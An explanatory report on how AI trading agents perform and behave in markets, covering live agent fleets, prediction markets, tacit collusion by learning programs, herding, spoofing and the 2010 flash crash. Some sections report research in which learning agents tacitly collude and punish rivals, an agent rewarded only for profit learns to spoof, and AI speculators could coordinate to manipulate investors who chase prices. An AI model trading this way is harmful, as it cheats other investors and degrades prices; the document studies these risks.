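Quoting a wider spread may not make a slow agent profitable. In the same example, three of the nine investors want a second share, and the half-spread on that share is 1.25 cents. A slow agent that offers only the second share earns 3.75 cents a minute from these investors and loses the same amount to snipers. To profit, it needs a market with fewer fast competitors or fewer sudden price jumps. A coarse tick can also keep the spread above the break-even level, but then the fast firms fill the front of the queue.

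An agent that takes other traders' quotes avoids sniping, because it has no resting orders. It pays the half-spread instead, so its forecasts must be good enough to cover the cost of getting in and out. This is much easier over longer periods. If price changes are independent from one minute to the next, their typical size grows with the square root of time. A share that typically moves by 1% in a day of 390 minutes would then typically move by 1% ÷ √390, or about 0.05%, in one minute. An agent whose forecasts capture a tenth of the typical move gains 0.5 basis points on a one-minute trade and 10 on a one-day trade, before costs. Getting in and out this way cost about 6 basis points in the London data, so the agent would lose 5.5 basis points on the one-minute trade and earn 4 on the one-day trade. Its skill may fade over longer horizons, however, since more unforeseen things can happen in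 a day.

The agent can also leave the trading to fast conventional code. A language model might write and test Mara's program, choose how far it should widen its quotes before a central bank announcement, and check the day's results for signs that something has changed. The model can take an hour over this work because the program still handles cancellations in microseconds. A firm that uses a model this way can improve its programs faster, but it loses that advantage once its rivals do the same.

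### How agents have done with live prices

Barton and colleagues give the most complete account so far of what language-model agents do when customers let them trade. Their laboratory operated both fleets of agents, so it had no obvious reason to publish bad results.

| | First fleet | Second fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Period in 2026 | 26 February to 18 March | 8 June to 15 August |
| Agents | 3,505 | 500 to 599, of which about 100 active at a time |
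| What they traded | 12 memecoins (joke cryptocurrencies) | About 100 perpetual futures, which track a price and never expire |
| Money | Customers' own | Mostly simulated accounts of $10,000 |
| Fee per trade | 2.3% | 0.055% in the adjusted results |
| Accounts in profit | 16.2% at the end | 15% in the final week |

In the first fleet, the median account ended with about half its money, partly because of fees. At 2.3% a trade, a coin has to rise by 4.8% before an agent can sell it without a loss, and buying and selling with the whole account 15 times at unchanged prices would lose half the money. Customers as a group withdrew 92% of what they had deposited, so larger accounts must have lost less or a few big winners must have offset other accounts' losses.

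The second fleet paid far lower fees and still lost $217,000 in its first seven weeks. It would have lost $148,000 without any fees. These figures are probably too favourable. The simulation filled orders of any size at the current price, left out the regular payments that holders of perpetual futures make to each other, and closed losing positions later than the real exchange would have.

Over the last four days, 41% of the fleet's completed trades made money, compared with 50% for a sample of retail traders on the same exchange who held positions for about as long. The sample came from the exchange's leaderboard, which may over-represent better traders. The agents' figure is based on only 353 trades, and Barton and colleagues warn that trades on the same day tend to win or lose together. The seven-week loss is stronger evidence than the four-day comparison.

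The agents tended to enter positions late, after the price had already moved an average of 1.4% in their favoured direction over the previous four hours. Over the next four hours, it moved slightly against them, though this could be chance. Positions held for at least a day had a median gain of 0.23% of the account, while those closed within an hour had a median loss of 0.15%. This fits the argument for longer horizons, but agents also tend to close losing positions early, which could by itself explain why the longer-held positions did better.

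Simple mechanical exit rules did better than the agents' own judgement. Barton and colleagues recalculated the results as if every position had closed automatically after a 2% loss or a 4% gain. The average result improved by 0.39 percentage points per position, mostly because the rule would have prevented a few very large losses. None of the 16 exit rules they tried made the fleet profitable.

Using a better model made no measurable difference either. On the 416 recorded situations, three leading models made decisions of almost identical quality. When Barton and colleagues removed the option of doing nothing and asked again, Claude Fable 5 changed its choice in 35% of cases and two Qwen models changed theirs in 90 to 95%. These changes did not measurably worsen the results, as expected when the models' choices are no better than chance.

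### Why short tests and old data mislead

Suppose a strategy earns 10% in an average year, and luck typically adds or subtracts another 10 percentage points. After two months, the expected gain is 1.7% and the typical effect of luck is 4.1%. It takes four years for the expected gain to reach twice the typical effect of luck. Barton and colleagues saw the effect of luck when they ran identical agents 15 minutes apart. In one pair, the first agent lost $88 and the second made $21.

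Most live tests are much shorter than four years. *When Agents Trade* (2025) describes Agent Market Arena, a continuing test in which agents trade once a day, and which had two months of results at publication. The arena runs several language models in each agent design, which helps separate the model's effect from that of the surrounding software. *LiveTradeBench* (2025), which also uses live data and covers more than the stock market, found that results on ordinary AI tests predicted trading results poorly.

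Historical data allow longer tests, but a language model trained on text from 2025 may have memorized which shares rose in 2023, so a test on 2023 prices partly measures memorization. Of the 80 trading studies that Xia and colleagues reviewed, 50 reported keeping the test period separate in time from the data used to build the agent, and 48 reported guarding against survivorship bias, which arises when a test includes only companies that still exist. Live trading avoids both problems, so a few months of live results can be more informative than a decade of simulated ones.

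People who use AI may do better than agents on their own. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) cites research by Sheng and colleagues in which hedge funds that adopted generative AI earned 2 to 4% a year more than other funds, after adjusting for risk. Funds with more money and better staff may have been quicker to adopt it, so the difference isn't necessarily due to AI.

### Related contracts in prediction markets

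Prediction markets such as Kalshi and Polymarket list contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise. Many of these contracts are logically related, and spotting the relation can require careful reading. Language models are better suited to that task than to competing on speed.

In this invented example, one contract pays if the central bank cuts interest rates by March, and another pays if it cuts them by June. A cut by March is also a cut by June, so the June contract should never be cheaper than the March one. An agent can buy "yes" on June for 57 cents and "no" on March for 39 cents, or 96 cents in total.

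| What happens | "Yes" on June pays | "No" on March pays | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut by March | $1 | $0 | $1 |
| First cut between April and June | $1 | $1 | $2 |
| No cut by June | $0 | $1 | $1 |

The agent gains at least 4 cents before fees. A fee of 2 cents on each contract would eliminate that minimum gain, and the agent's money is tied up until the contracts pay out. The price of the second contract may also change after the agent has bought the first.

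The larger risk is that the two contracts have different rules. If the June contract counts only cuts at scheduled meetings, an emergency cut in February could make both of the agent's contracts worthless. A 4% chance of this outcome is enough to remove the expected profit, ignoring the chance that both contracts pay out, for a total of $2. An agent that reads both sets of rules correctly has an advantage over a program that only compares titles. But once the agent has confirmed that two contracts match, a simple program can watch their prices, and traders compete on speed again.

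### Whether agents can learn from each other's trades

In Glosten and Milgrom's model, a dealer infers what customers know from their trades. If AI agents replace human traders, they need to make similar inferences, often about traders who are also inferring what others know.

Galanis tested this in 1,772 small prediction markets, each with three AI traders who received different clues about a yes-or-no question. Together, the clues revealed the answer. The traders took turns trading with an automated market maker that always quoted a price, so speed gave none of them an advantage. In theory, fully rational traders would always push the price to the right answer.

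The experiment had four levels of difficulty. In the easiest, a trader had to work out only one other trader's clue. The hardest resembles a well-known puzzle in which two children with dirty faces can each see the other's face but not their own, and a parent tells them that at least one face is dirty. At first, neither child knows whether their own face is dirty. But when the other child doesn't speak up, each can conclude that the other also sees a dirty face, so their own must be dirty. In a market, this means learning from trades that others did not make.

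In the January 2026 markets, the median price of the correct answer was close to $1 at the two easier levels. It was 73 cents at the hard level and 50 cents at the hardest, no better than a coin toss. The average market did much worse than the median because some markets put a very low price on the correct answer. More capable models mainly reduced the number of these failures.

Longer trading, public messages between agents and instructions to plan ahead had no significant effect on accuracy. In a second set of 1,728 markets, Galanis told the agents what had worked in the first set, but that didn't help either. This may be because the agents revealed more of their clues in their messages in rounds three and six, as if they expected the market to end then, even when it ran for nine rounds.

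In April, Galanis ran another 576 markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These models did better at the three easier levels. At the hardest level they failed about as often as before, but more of their wrong prices were near 50 cents and fewer were close to the wrong answer, which is better for anyone who relies on the price.

People also struggle with this kind of reasoning, and most manage no more than two steps of it. In 664 experimental markets with human traders, studied by Page and Siemroth and cited by Galanis, prices reflected less than half of the traders' private information. The experiment with AI agents is therefore weak evidence that they would make prices less accurate than people do, but it does show that they can fail to pool what they know even when they have plenty of time.

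### Who lets agents trade

Financial firms use AI widely but rarely let it trade on its own. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed firms for *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 86% of the 196 firms that responded used some form of AI. Of the 105 that answered the detailed questions, 80% had deployed AI agents.

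| What the agents may do | Share of the 105 firms |
|---|---|
| Support human decisions | 80% |
| Carry out actions within fixed rules | 46% |
| Act alone, with human approval for some actions | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with little human involvement | 2% |

Two per cent of the sample is about two firms. No more than 9% of firms used agents for sensitive tasks such as executing trades or making payments, or expected to within the coming year. The sample includes banks and insurers that do little trading, so the figures reflect finance in general more than HFT firms. They also don't mean that people approve most trades, because conventional trading programs have traded without human approval for decades.

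Reports from the trading industry are similar. *AI Adoption Accelerates in Capital Markets, but Autonomy Remains Limited* (Lyudvig, 2026) covers a survey in which nearly half of the firms regularly used generative AI. The traders interviewed in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) cited the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships. These traders have an interest in defending their own role, but relationships do matter for large trades that people still negotiate. Individual investors may adopt agents faster than institutions. In May 2026, according to Galanis, the US brokerage Robinhood announced that customers could connect their own AI agents to their accounts.

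### A race for the first offer

An exchange's rules give priority to early orders. AI agents can create a similar advantage in a market without such a rule. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which customers' agents ordered from the agents of businesses such as Mexican restaurants. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses.

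A customer might want a certain dish at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. The customer's agent searched for restaurants, exchanged messages with their agents, received offers and paid for one. An order that met all the requirements was worth twice the average price of its items, and any other order was worth nothing. If the average price was $12, a suitable meal was worth $24, so a customer who paid $13 for it was $11 better off. If the restaurant had no live music, the customer lost the full price of the meal.

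Every model that Bansal and colleagues tested strongly favoured the first offer it received, even though the agents could have waited and compared offers. This made a fast response 10 to 30 times as valuable as a better offer. Suppose an agent receives offers from three restaurants and is ten times as likely to choose the first as either of the others. The first restaurant to answer would get 83% of the orders, whatever it serves, so restaurants would have more reason to pay for faster replies than for better food.

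When Bansal and colleagues raised the number of search results from three to 100, customers' total gains fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few of the businesses on the list. Bansal and colleagues suspect that agents with more options start more conversations with unsuitable businesses, and then accept an early offer from one of them. They ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so its result may understate what the model could do.

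The trading agents of Barton and colleagues showed a related weakness. The agents' screen listed the three coins that had risen most, and they chose the third-ranked coin about 1.75 times as often as the fourth, which wasn't listed.

The marketplace used invented customers and models from 2025, and newer models may be more patient. Without waiting for those models, a marketplace could collect offers for a few seconds and show them all at once in random order, much as a batch auction does with orders. A restaurant would then gain nothing by answering a millisecond sooner, and customers would hardly notice the delay.

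## What happens when many AI agents trade together

So far, each agent's rivals have mostly been people and conventional programs. When many learning agents share a market, each one's profit depends on what the others have learned. They may compete less aggressively, make the same mistake at the same time, or learn to profit by misleading other traders. Nearly all the evidence comes from simulations and small laboratory experiments, because few agents yet trade large sums unsupervised.

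### Learning from profits alone

Most of this research uses Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. The program keeps a table with a row for every situation it can distinguish and a column for every action, such as buying 3,000 shares. Each cell holds an estimate of the profit that the action leads to. The program usually picks the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes picks one at random, and does so less often as training goes on. After each trade it updates one cell:

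new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit just made + ρ × best estimate in the next situation)

The weight α determines how quickly new results replace old ones, and ρ determines how much future profits count. If the old estimate is $10, the term in brackets is $20 and α is 0.01, the new estimate is $10.10. The program has no model of how the market works and no information about who its rivals are.

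### Two speculators who hold back

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated programs of this kind in an extended version of Kyle's model. In each period, two speculators learn the true value of a new asset and decide how much to trade. They trade alongside Kyle's noise traders and a group of investors who ignore the news and buy whenever the price is below the asset's long-run average value. The market maker sets a price that keeps both its inventory and its pricing errors small.

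An invented example shows what speculators could gain by competing less. Two speculators learn that a share is worth $1.20 more than its usual price, and each 1,000 shares they buy raises the price by 10 cents.

| | Shares bought | Price rises by | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each maximises its own profit | 4,000 each | $0.80 | $1,600 each |
| Both hold back, as a cartel would | 3,000 each | $0.60 | $1,800 each |
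| One holds back and the other cheats | 3,000 and 4,500 | $0.75 | $1,350 and $2,025 |

Holding back is better for the pair, but each could earn more by cheating. Holding back also makes the price less accurate. The price reflects only half of the good news under the cartel, compared with two thirds under competition.

The programs learned to limit their trading without exchanging any messages. When there was little noise trading, they earned about 10% more than competing speculators would. A perfect cartel would earn 12.5% more in the example, so the programs captured roughly three quarters of the extra profit available.

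In that quiet market, each program punished the other for trading too much. The programs received the previous period's price and the asset's true value as inputs, so an unusually large price move was a sign that somebody had traded aggressively. To test for punishment, Dou and colleagues waited until the programs had finished learning, then added an unexpected order from the noise traders. An order equal to 0.25% of a speculator's usual trade had no effect on average. Orders of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% set off a similar burst of aggressive trading in the next period and a weaker one in the period after. When Dou and colleagues removed the previous price from the programs' inputs, the extra profit disappeared.

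The programs learned this response on their own. Early in training, when rivals act at random, aggressive trading looks profitable. Once both programs trade aggressively, the estimated value of doing so falls, eventually dropping below that of cautious trading in situations where the last price move was moderate. Cautious trading then produces another moderate move, which recreates the same situation and reinforces the habit. After a large price move, aggressive trading still has the higher estimated value, so the programs trade aggressively, which works as a punishment.

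### A mistake that pays

When there is a lot of noise trading, a speculator can learn little from the price about what the other speculator did, so this kind of punishment can't work. The programs still earned more than they would under competition, because they made the same learning error.

Suppose the noise traders in the example buy or sell 10,000 shares, which moves the price up or down by a dollar. The other speculator buys 3,000.

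| | Noise traders buy | Noise traders sell | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program buys 3,000 | −$1,200 | $4,800 | $1,800 |
| The program buys 4,000 | −$2,000 | $6,000 | $2,000 |

Buying 4,000 is better on average. But after a few unlucky losses of $2,000, the program's estimate for that action drops so far that it rarely tries it again, and the estimate stays too low. After a lucky gain of $6,000, the program repeats the action and the estimate comes back down. Profits vary more on large trades, so the program is more likely to abandon them. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity", and it increases both speculators' profits.

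The two mechanisms respond differently to changes in the simulated market.

| | Learned punishment | Shared learning error |
|---|---|---|
| Where it appears | Little noise trading and many investors who ignore news | Much noise trading, or few investors who ignore news |
| After one program trades aggressively for a period | Both trade aggressively | The other does not react |
| More noise trading | Less extra profit | More extra profit |
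| More weight on future profits | More extra profit | Almost no effect |
| More speculators | Less extra profit, from four upwards | Less extra profit |

With either mechanism, more collusion meant less liquidity, less information in prices and larger pricing errors. Who lost money depended on the market. In one simulation with little noise trading, each speculator earned about 54 units per period, all from investors who ignored news. With heavy noise trading, the speculators earned about the same, but noise traders bore 20 of the total loss of 108.

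Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion", which means a secret agreement, because the Wharton paper reports no agreement or intent. The objection is strong for the learning error, where neither program responds to the other's behaviour, but weaker for learned punishment, which has the same effect as threats in a human cartel. The word matters legally because antitrust enforcement looks for communication or shared intent, which these programs lack, but it makes no difference to the investor on the other side of the trade.

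### Market makers who stop undercutting

Learning programs can also overcharge when they quote prices. Colliard, Foucault and Lovo (2025), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Liquidity in Securities Markets*, simulated two such programs as market makers in a version of Glosten and Milgrom's market. A share is equally likely to be worth 0 or 4. A client who may buy one share asks both programs for a price. The program with the lower price gets any sale, and the two split it if their prices are equal. Clients are more likely to buy when the share is worth 4, so the programs face adverse selection. Each program chooses from 139 prices and quotes to a million clients, one after another.

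Competition would bring the price to about 2.68. In 1,000 runs, the programs' final price averaged 4.97 and was always above the competitive price. Since the share is worth 2 on average, the average half-spread was 2.97, more than four times the competitive 0.68.

These programs could not have learned to punish each other, because they had no record of past prices or trades. Instead, they failed to learn that undercutting is profitable. Suppose both charge 5.00, which earns each an average of 0.30 per client. A program that cuts its price to 4.90 gets all the business and earns an average of 0.59. But its profit on any one client is 0, 0.90 or 4.90, depending on whether the client buys and what the share turns out to be worth. The standard deviation of that profit is 1.71, about six times the average gain from undercutting. Even a program that knew its exact average profit at 5.00 would need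 about 140 tries at 4.90 before the gain was twice the typical error in its estimate. Random exploration gives it about 90 tries per price, though programs also test prices in other ways early in training.

Undercutting pays less as prices fall, while the noise remains, so the price war stops too soon. This explains several results that ordinary theory does not predict:

- When clients' valuations vary more, the programs charge more, although the competitive price falls.
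- A smaller tick helps at first, but a very small one can widen spreads, because the programs have more prices to test and try each of them less often.
- When a share becomes riskier, the programs soon raise their prices. When it becomes safer, they leave them unchanged, since higher profits only confirm the old choice.
- Additional market makers bring prices closer to the competitive level, whereas in theory two are enough.

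The last result has some support from market data. Colliard and colleagues cite a study of Canadian stocks by Brogaard and Garriott, who found that the same improvement happened gradually as high-frequency market makers entered. Those firms may not have used learning programs, so the match is suggestive at best.

### How much depends on simple programs and stable markets

Both sets of results come from simulations whose periods don't correspond to any fixed length of real time. Dou and colleagues ran theirs until no program had changed its strategy for a million periods, which took between 20 million and 50 billion periods. At one period per second of the US trading day, that would take between three and 8,500 years. At one per millisecond, it would take between six hours and eight and a half years. But in every period, traders must also receive new private information and learn the asset's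 final value, which no real speculator does every millisecond.

Learned punishment takes long training, which is a serious objection to it. But firms can train programs in simulated markets first, and Dou and colleagues report that hedge funds often do. A program trained that way would have learned to cooperate with its simulated rivals, though, and a competitor trained elsewhere may not respond as they did.

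For the market makers, the objection works the other way, because more exploration makes their prices more competitive and shorter training should therefore make overcharging worse. HEC Paris' *AI Trading Algorithms Can Make Markets Less Competitive* (2026), a summary by the three researchers, suggests that the programs might need billions of trades to learn to compete, and that markets change too fast for that. The programs' owners may not want them to learn to compete, either. When Colliard and colleagues let the market makers choose how much to explore, neither chose much more exploration than in the main experiment, because exploring costs money and the rival's program eventually cuts its price as well.

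Better programs might avoid the learning error. A programmer could easily add a rule to undercut a rival who charges 5.00 for something worth about 2.70, and the program wouldn't need 140 tries to learn it. Neither main experiment includes a conventional competitor with such a rule, which is probably the largest gap between these simulations and a real exchange. One such firm would take most of the business from the two market makers. More capable programs may not prevent learned punishment, however, because the speculators cooperated more when they had more information about the past.

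The speculators in the main experiments also used identical programs. In an earlier version of the paper, Dou and colleagues write that using identical programs helps collusion but is not necessary for it. They also let the programs choose how sophisticated their own learning should be. The programs often settled on less sophisticated learning, even though either could have gained by upgrading while the other did not.

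This can also happen without AI. In a 1994 study cited by Dou and colleagues, Christie and Schultz asked why Nasdaq's human dealers avoided quoting prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept spreads wide. The simulations show that programs can reach similar outcomes without anyone intending it, but they can't show how often this happens in real markets.

### Language models that ignore the crowd

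Agents can also harm a market by all trading in the same direction. Herding means ignoring one's own information and copying other traders. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2026), Hansen and Lee, two economists in the Federal Reserve System, tested language models for herding by repeating an experiment that Cipriani and Guarino had run with finance professionals.

An asset starts at a price of 50 and may turn out to be worth 0 or 100. Each trader gets a private signal, white for good news or blue for bad news, which is right 70% of the time. Traders also see the earlier trades. They each state what they would do after a white signal and after a blue one. One of them then trades, and a market maker adjusts the price.

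In the first version, everyone knows that there is news, so the price fully reflects past trades and traders always do best by following their own signals. In the second, there is only a 15% chance of news, so the market maker adjusts the price cautiously. Traders with a signal, however, know that the earlier trades probably came from others with signals, so copying those trades can be the most profitable choice.

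| Share of decisions | People, news certain | AI, news certain | People, news uncertain | AI, news uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the signal, whichever colour | 45.7% | 61.0% | 50.9% | 97.4% |
| Follow one colour, don't trade on the other | 19.6% | 29.5% | 20.1% | 2.6% |
| Copy the majority regardless of the signal | 4.9% | 0% | 6.2% | 0% |
| Trade against the majority regardless of the signal | 8.9% | 9.4% | 2.4% | 0% |

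The AI figures average four models from 2024 and 2025, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3. The models never copied the majority, but in the second version this was often a mistake. In one case, four buys and one sale had raised the price to 62. Claude 3.7 ignored these trades and estimated the asset's value at 70 after a white signal and 30 after a blue one. Taking the trades into account gives 96 and 83, so buying was right after either signal. Herding would have been the better choice in about 37% of decisions.

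When Hansen and Lee prompted the models to maximise profit, the models herded in 47% of cases, and their average expected payoff rose from 3.80 to 14.95 in the experiment's currency. A trading firm would presumably give its agents a similar instruction, so the lack of herding without it may not persist outside the laboratory.

The models weren't purely logical either, since the colours used to present news affected how they traded. When good news was green and bad news was red, they followed their signals 98.5% of the time. This fell to 50.8% when the colours were swapped, and in a quarter of cases they bought on bad news and sold on good.

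This was a laboratory experiment with eight trading rounds per session and no real time horizon. Barton and colleagues ran fleets of language-model agents that provide some market data at a horizon of hours. Those agents tended to enter positions after the price had already moved in the direction they were betting on.

The design also excludes another way for agents to move together, because each trader in the experiment gets a separate signal. Real agents may read the same report with the same model. Suppose 100 agents each judge a piece of news correctly 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, about 70 buy on good news, and the majority is almost always right. But if all 100 share one model's reading, they all trade in the same direction, as if they had copied each other, and they are all wrong 30% of the time.

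### A run on an investment fund

An investor's best choice sometimes depends on what other investors do. If many investors withdraw from a fund at once, the fund may have to sell its assets at low prices, which hurts those who stay. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, European Central Bank, 2026) simulated the decision whether to withdraw with Q-learning programs and with language models.

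| State of the economy | Best response | Q-learning investors | Language-model investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Stay, whatever others do | All withdrew even in some cases where the fund was safe | Stayed |
| Intermediate | Stay if others stay, withdraw if they withdraw | All withdrew | Split unpredictably |

The Q-learning programs made the same kind of error as the speculators who abandoned large trades. In an invented example, withdrawing always pays 90, while staying pays 110 unless there is a default, which happens one time in 20 and pays nothing. Staying is therefore worth 104.5 on average. But if a program's estimate for staying is 110 and it gives new results a weight of 0.2, a single default cuts the estimate to 88. The program then withdraws except when it explores, so it has little chance to correct the mistake. Psychologists call this the hot stove effect, after the cat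 that burns itself once and then avoids even cold stoves. The error was profitable for the speculators because it reduced competition, but here it leaves all the investors worse off.

The language models did not learn from past losses, so a default could not make them more likely to leave. They had difficulty predicting what the others would do. At intermediate levels of economic strength, theory allows two outcomes, everyone staying or everyone leaving, and identical models with identical instructions formed different expectations. When Anand and colleagues gave each model a slightly different private estimate of the economy's strength, their expectations moved closer together and they took the same action. The Q-learning programs did not respond to these estimates.

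The simulation concerns withdrawals from funds, which happen over days, so it has little bearing on trading within a second. Its most useful result is that the type of AI mattered as much as the economic conditions. A regulator who knows only that investors "use AI" can't tell which of the two patterns to expect.

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, is building a more realistic test with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. *Project Logos* (2026) describes a simulated market in which language-model agents manage portfolios alongside managers that follow fixed rules. The three institutions want to learn how the agents interpret information and respond to constraints over time, and what makes their decisions more or less alike. The project started on 4 June 2026, and the launch announcement contained no results.

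### Orders that are meant to mislead

Spoofing is placing orders with the intention of cancelling them before they trade, to give a false impression of supply or demand. It is illegal in the United States and the European Union.

Suppose a stock has a bid of 10.00 and an ask of 10.02, and a trader wants to sell 1,000 shares.

1. The trader posts an order to buy 20,000 shares at 9.99, behind a long queue, so that it is unlikely to trade.
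2. Other programs read the large order as a sign that the price will rise, and one of them raises the bid to 10.01.
3. The trader sells 1,000 shares at 10.01 and cancels the large order.

The trader gains $10, and the buyer pays a cent more per share because of demand that didn't exist. The trick works only because other programs draw conclusions from the order book, which is usually sensible.

A learning agent could discover spoofing by trial and error. In a 2022 simulation, *Learning Not to Spoof*, the computer scientist David Byrd rewarded a trading agent only for profit, and it learned to spoof. When Byrd added a penalty for behaviour that a separate program recognised as spoofing, the agent stayed profitable without spoofing. Such an agent poses a problem for the law, which defines spoofing by the trader's intention. The owner may not have intended to spoof, and the agent has only a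 table or network of numbers that scores some actions higher than others. Because spoofing requires quick cancellation, small learning programs are more likely to do it than slow language models.

Another form of manipulation uses real trades. Positive-feedback investors buy because a price has risen and sell because it has fallen. *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (Knowledge at Wharton, 2026) reports research, featuring Dou and Goldstein, on how informed AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate these investors.

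An invented example shows why planning and coordination would matter. Two speculators know that a share is worth 10.00.

| Step | What happens | Price afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| First | The speculators buy 10,000 shares at an average of 10.05 | 10.10 |
| Second | Investors who chase the rise buy as well | 10.30 |
| Third | The speculators sell at an average of 10.20 | 10.10 |
| Later | The price returns to the share's value | 10.00 |

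The speculators make $1,500, and the latecomers lose money. A program would pay 10.05 for a share worth 10.00 only if it took the later sale into account. If one speculator sells before the latecomers arrive, the price falls and the other loses money. Here the price moves without any news, whereas in the collusion simulations prices moved too little in response to news.

The Wharton work describes what such speculators could do and is not evidence that any have done it. The scheme also needs enough investors who chase rising prices. Hansen and Lee's models would have been hard to exploit in their original form because they ignored past trades, but they might have bought as prices rose if instructed to maximise profit.

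### Prices that people can't interpret

Even honest agents may make a market harder to understand. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, presented at the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City's Jackson Hole conference, Brunnermeier (2026) called this problem asymmetric understanding. The AI agent can predict how people will respond, but people can't translate the agent's reasons into concepts of their own. This differs from ordinary asymmetric information, where a dealer doesn't know a fact that an insider knows but could understand it if told.

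Rajan argues in *Discussion of Brunnermeier* that an observer can infer the information behind a price by knowing how human traders pursue profit. The dealer in Glosten and Milgrom's model does the same on a small scale, since how far the dealer should raise quotes after a purchase depends on how many customers are informed. A dealer who doesn't know how buyers make decisions can't tell how far to raise them.

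The argument is theoretical, and Brunnermeier describes it as a speculative look at an extreme scenario. Saphir, who reported on the talk for a news agency, noted that the paper contains almost no equations. The paper gives no measurements of prices becoming less informative, and it predicts that the benefits of AI in finance will outweigh the risks.

Dealers also don't need to understand why their customers trade, as long as those customers behave consistently. The market maker in Dou and colleagues' simulation had no information about how the speculators learned. It compared orders from the last 10,000 periods with the assets' eventual values and set its prices accordingly. Banks and trading firms have long estimated price impact from past data in a similar way. The method fails when agents change their behaviour faster than the data accumulate, or when they learn how the estimate works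 and trade to distort it.

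## Sudden crashes, faulty deployments and the controls against them

When Mara's program can't determine why people are selling, it protects her by bidding for fewer shares at lower prices, and it stops buying once it holds as many as she is prepared to own. Both rules are sensible for one firm, but if every fast firm follows them at the same time, one large seller can run out of willing buyers within minutes.

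### How selling speeds up

Suppose a fund wants to sell 20,000 futures contracts. Each minute its program sells 9% of the previous minute's market volume, which is normally 10,000 contracts. Investors who hold for days or longer buy 300 contracts a minute from the fund at the current price. Fast market makers buy the rest, but together they won't hold more than 3,000.

1. The program sells 900 contracts a minute. Long-term investors take 300 and market makers take 600.
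2. After five minutes the market makers are full. Those at their limits sell, mostly to other market makers, who soon want to sell too.
3. The same contracts change hands over and over, and volume doubles to 20,000 a minute. The program now sells 1,800 contracts a minute, although no new buyer has arrived.
4. The price has to fall until long-term investors want 1,800 contracts a minute instead of 300.

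The last step is slow because a pension fund manager who sees the price drop will want to check for bad news before buying, which may take several minutes. Meanwhile, the market makers can pass contracts among themselves a thousand times.

### The afternoon of 6 May 2010

The US futures and securities regulators, the CFTC and the SEC, reconstructed the 2010 "flash crash" in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). Worries about European government debt had already pushed shares down that day. By 2:30 pm in New York, bids for the E-mini, the main S&P 500 futures contract, had fallen from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion.

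| Time | What happened in the E-mini |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | A mutual fund company starts a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, at 9% of the previous minute's volume. The program has no limit on price or time. |
| 2:32 to 2:41 | HFT firms, other market makers, arbitrageurs and long-term investors buy. The HFT firms build up a net position of about 3,300 contracts. |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | HFT firms sell about 2,000 contracts to reduce that position. The price falls by about 3%. |
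| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | HFT firms trade more than 27,000 contracts, 49% of all volume, but buy only about 200 more than they sell. The price falls another 1.7%. |
| 2:45:28 | Only about $58 million of bids remain. The exchange, CME, automatically pauses trading for five seconds. |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price soon starts to recover. |
| About 2:51 | The fund's program finishes. |

The fund company had sold a similar quantity before, using some manual trading and several programs that took account of price and time. Selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours in that earlier sale but about 20 minutes in this one, because the rate of selling now depended on trading volume, and much of that volume came from market makers trading with each other.

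The program had sold about 35,000 contracts when the price reached its low. It sold the other 40,000 in about six minutes while prices were rising. The size of the order therefore can't explain the crash by itself, and the availability of buyers mattered just as much.

Arbitrageurs spread the selling from Chicago to the stock market, where a second crisis followed. Many firms that quoted share prices had programmed their systems to pause after a sudden move so that people could check for bad data or real news. Some firms returned with wider quotes, and others stayed away. In some shares the only quotes left were "stub quotes" at prices like one cent or $100,000, which market makers had posted to meet a formal duty to quote, never expecting anyone to accept them. The exchanges later cancelled over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities, made at prices at least 60% away from the securities'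 values moments earlier. Even so, 98% of the shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 changed hands within 10% of their 2:40 price.

### Whether high-frequency traders were to blame

Kirilenko, Kyle, Samadi and Tuzun (2017), in *The Flash Crash*, used CME's records of every E-mini trade on the day of the crash and the three days before, including the account behind each one. They classed 16 accounts as high-frequency traders. These accounts traded in the same way during the crash as on the earlier days, holding small positions for short periods. The less active market makers, however, changed their behaviour as prices fell.

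Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that HFT firms did not cause the crash. In an earlier version of the paper, they added that the firms' response to the selling made prices more volatile. Both statements can be true. Between 2:32 and 2:45, long-term sellers sold over 80,000 contracts net and long-term buyers bought about 50,000. Someone had to hold the remaining contracts, roughly 30,000, for a while, and the HFT firms were never going to hold more than a few thousand. A broker who looked only at volume would have greatly overestimated the liquidity these firms were providing.

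The fund's share of the blame is also disputed. CME pointed out that 75,000 contracts were about 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume. In 2015 US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, with using large sell orders to spoof the market. According to the CFTC, those orders at times made up more than a fifth of the sell side of the E-mini book. Sarao pleaded guilty the next year. But he had switched off the program that placed them by about 2:40, before the steepest part of the fall, so his orders may have weakened the market without setting off the final drop.

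### Telling an empty book from bad news

Smaller episodes are much more common. The best bid may drop three ticks in a fraction of a second. If bad news caused the drop, the bid will stay down, so an agent that wants to sell should hurry. If bids have only run out, it will probably recover, so the agent should wait.

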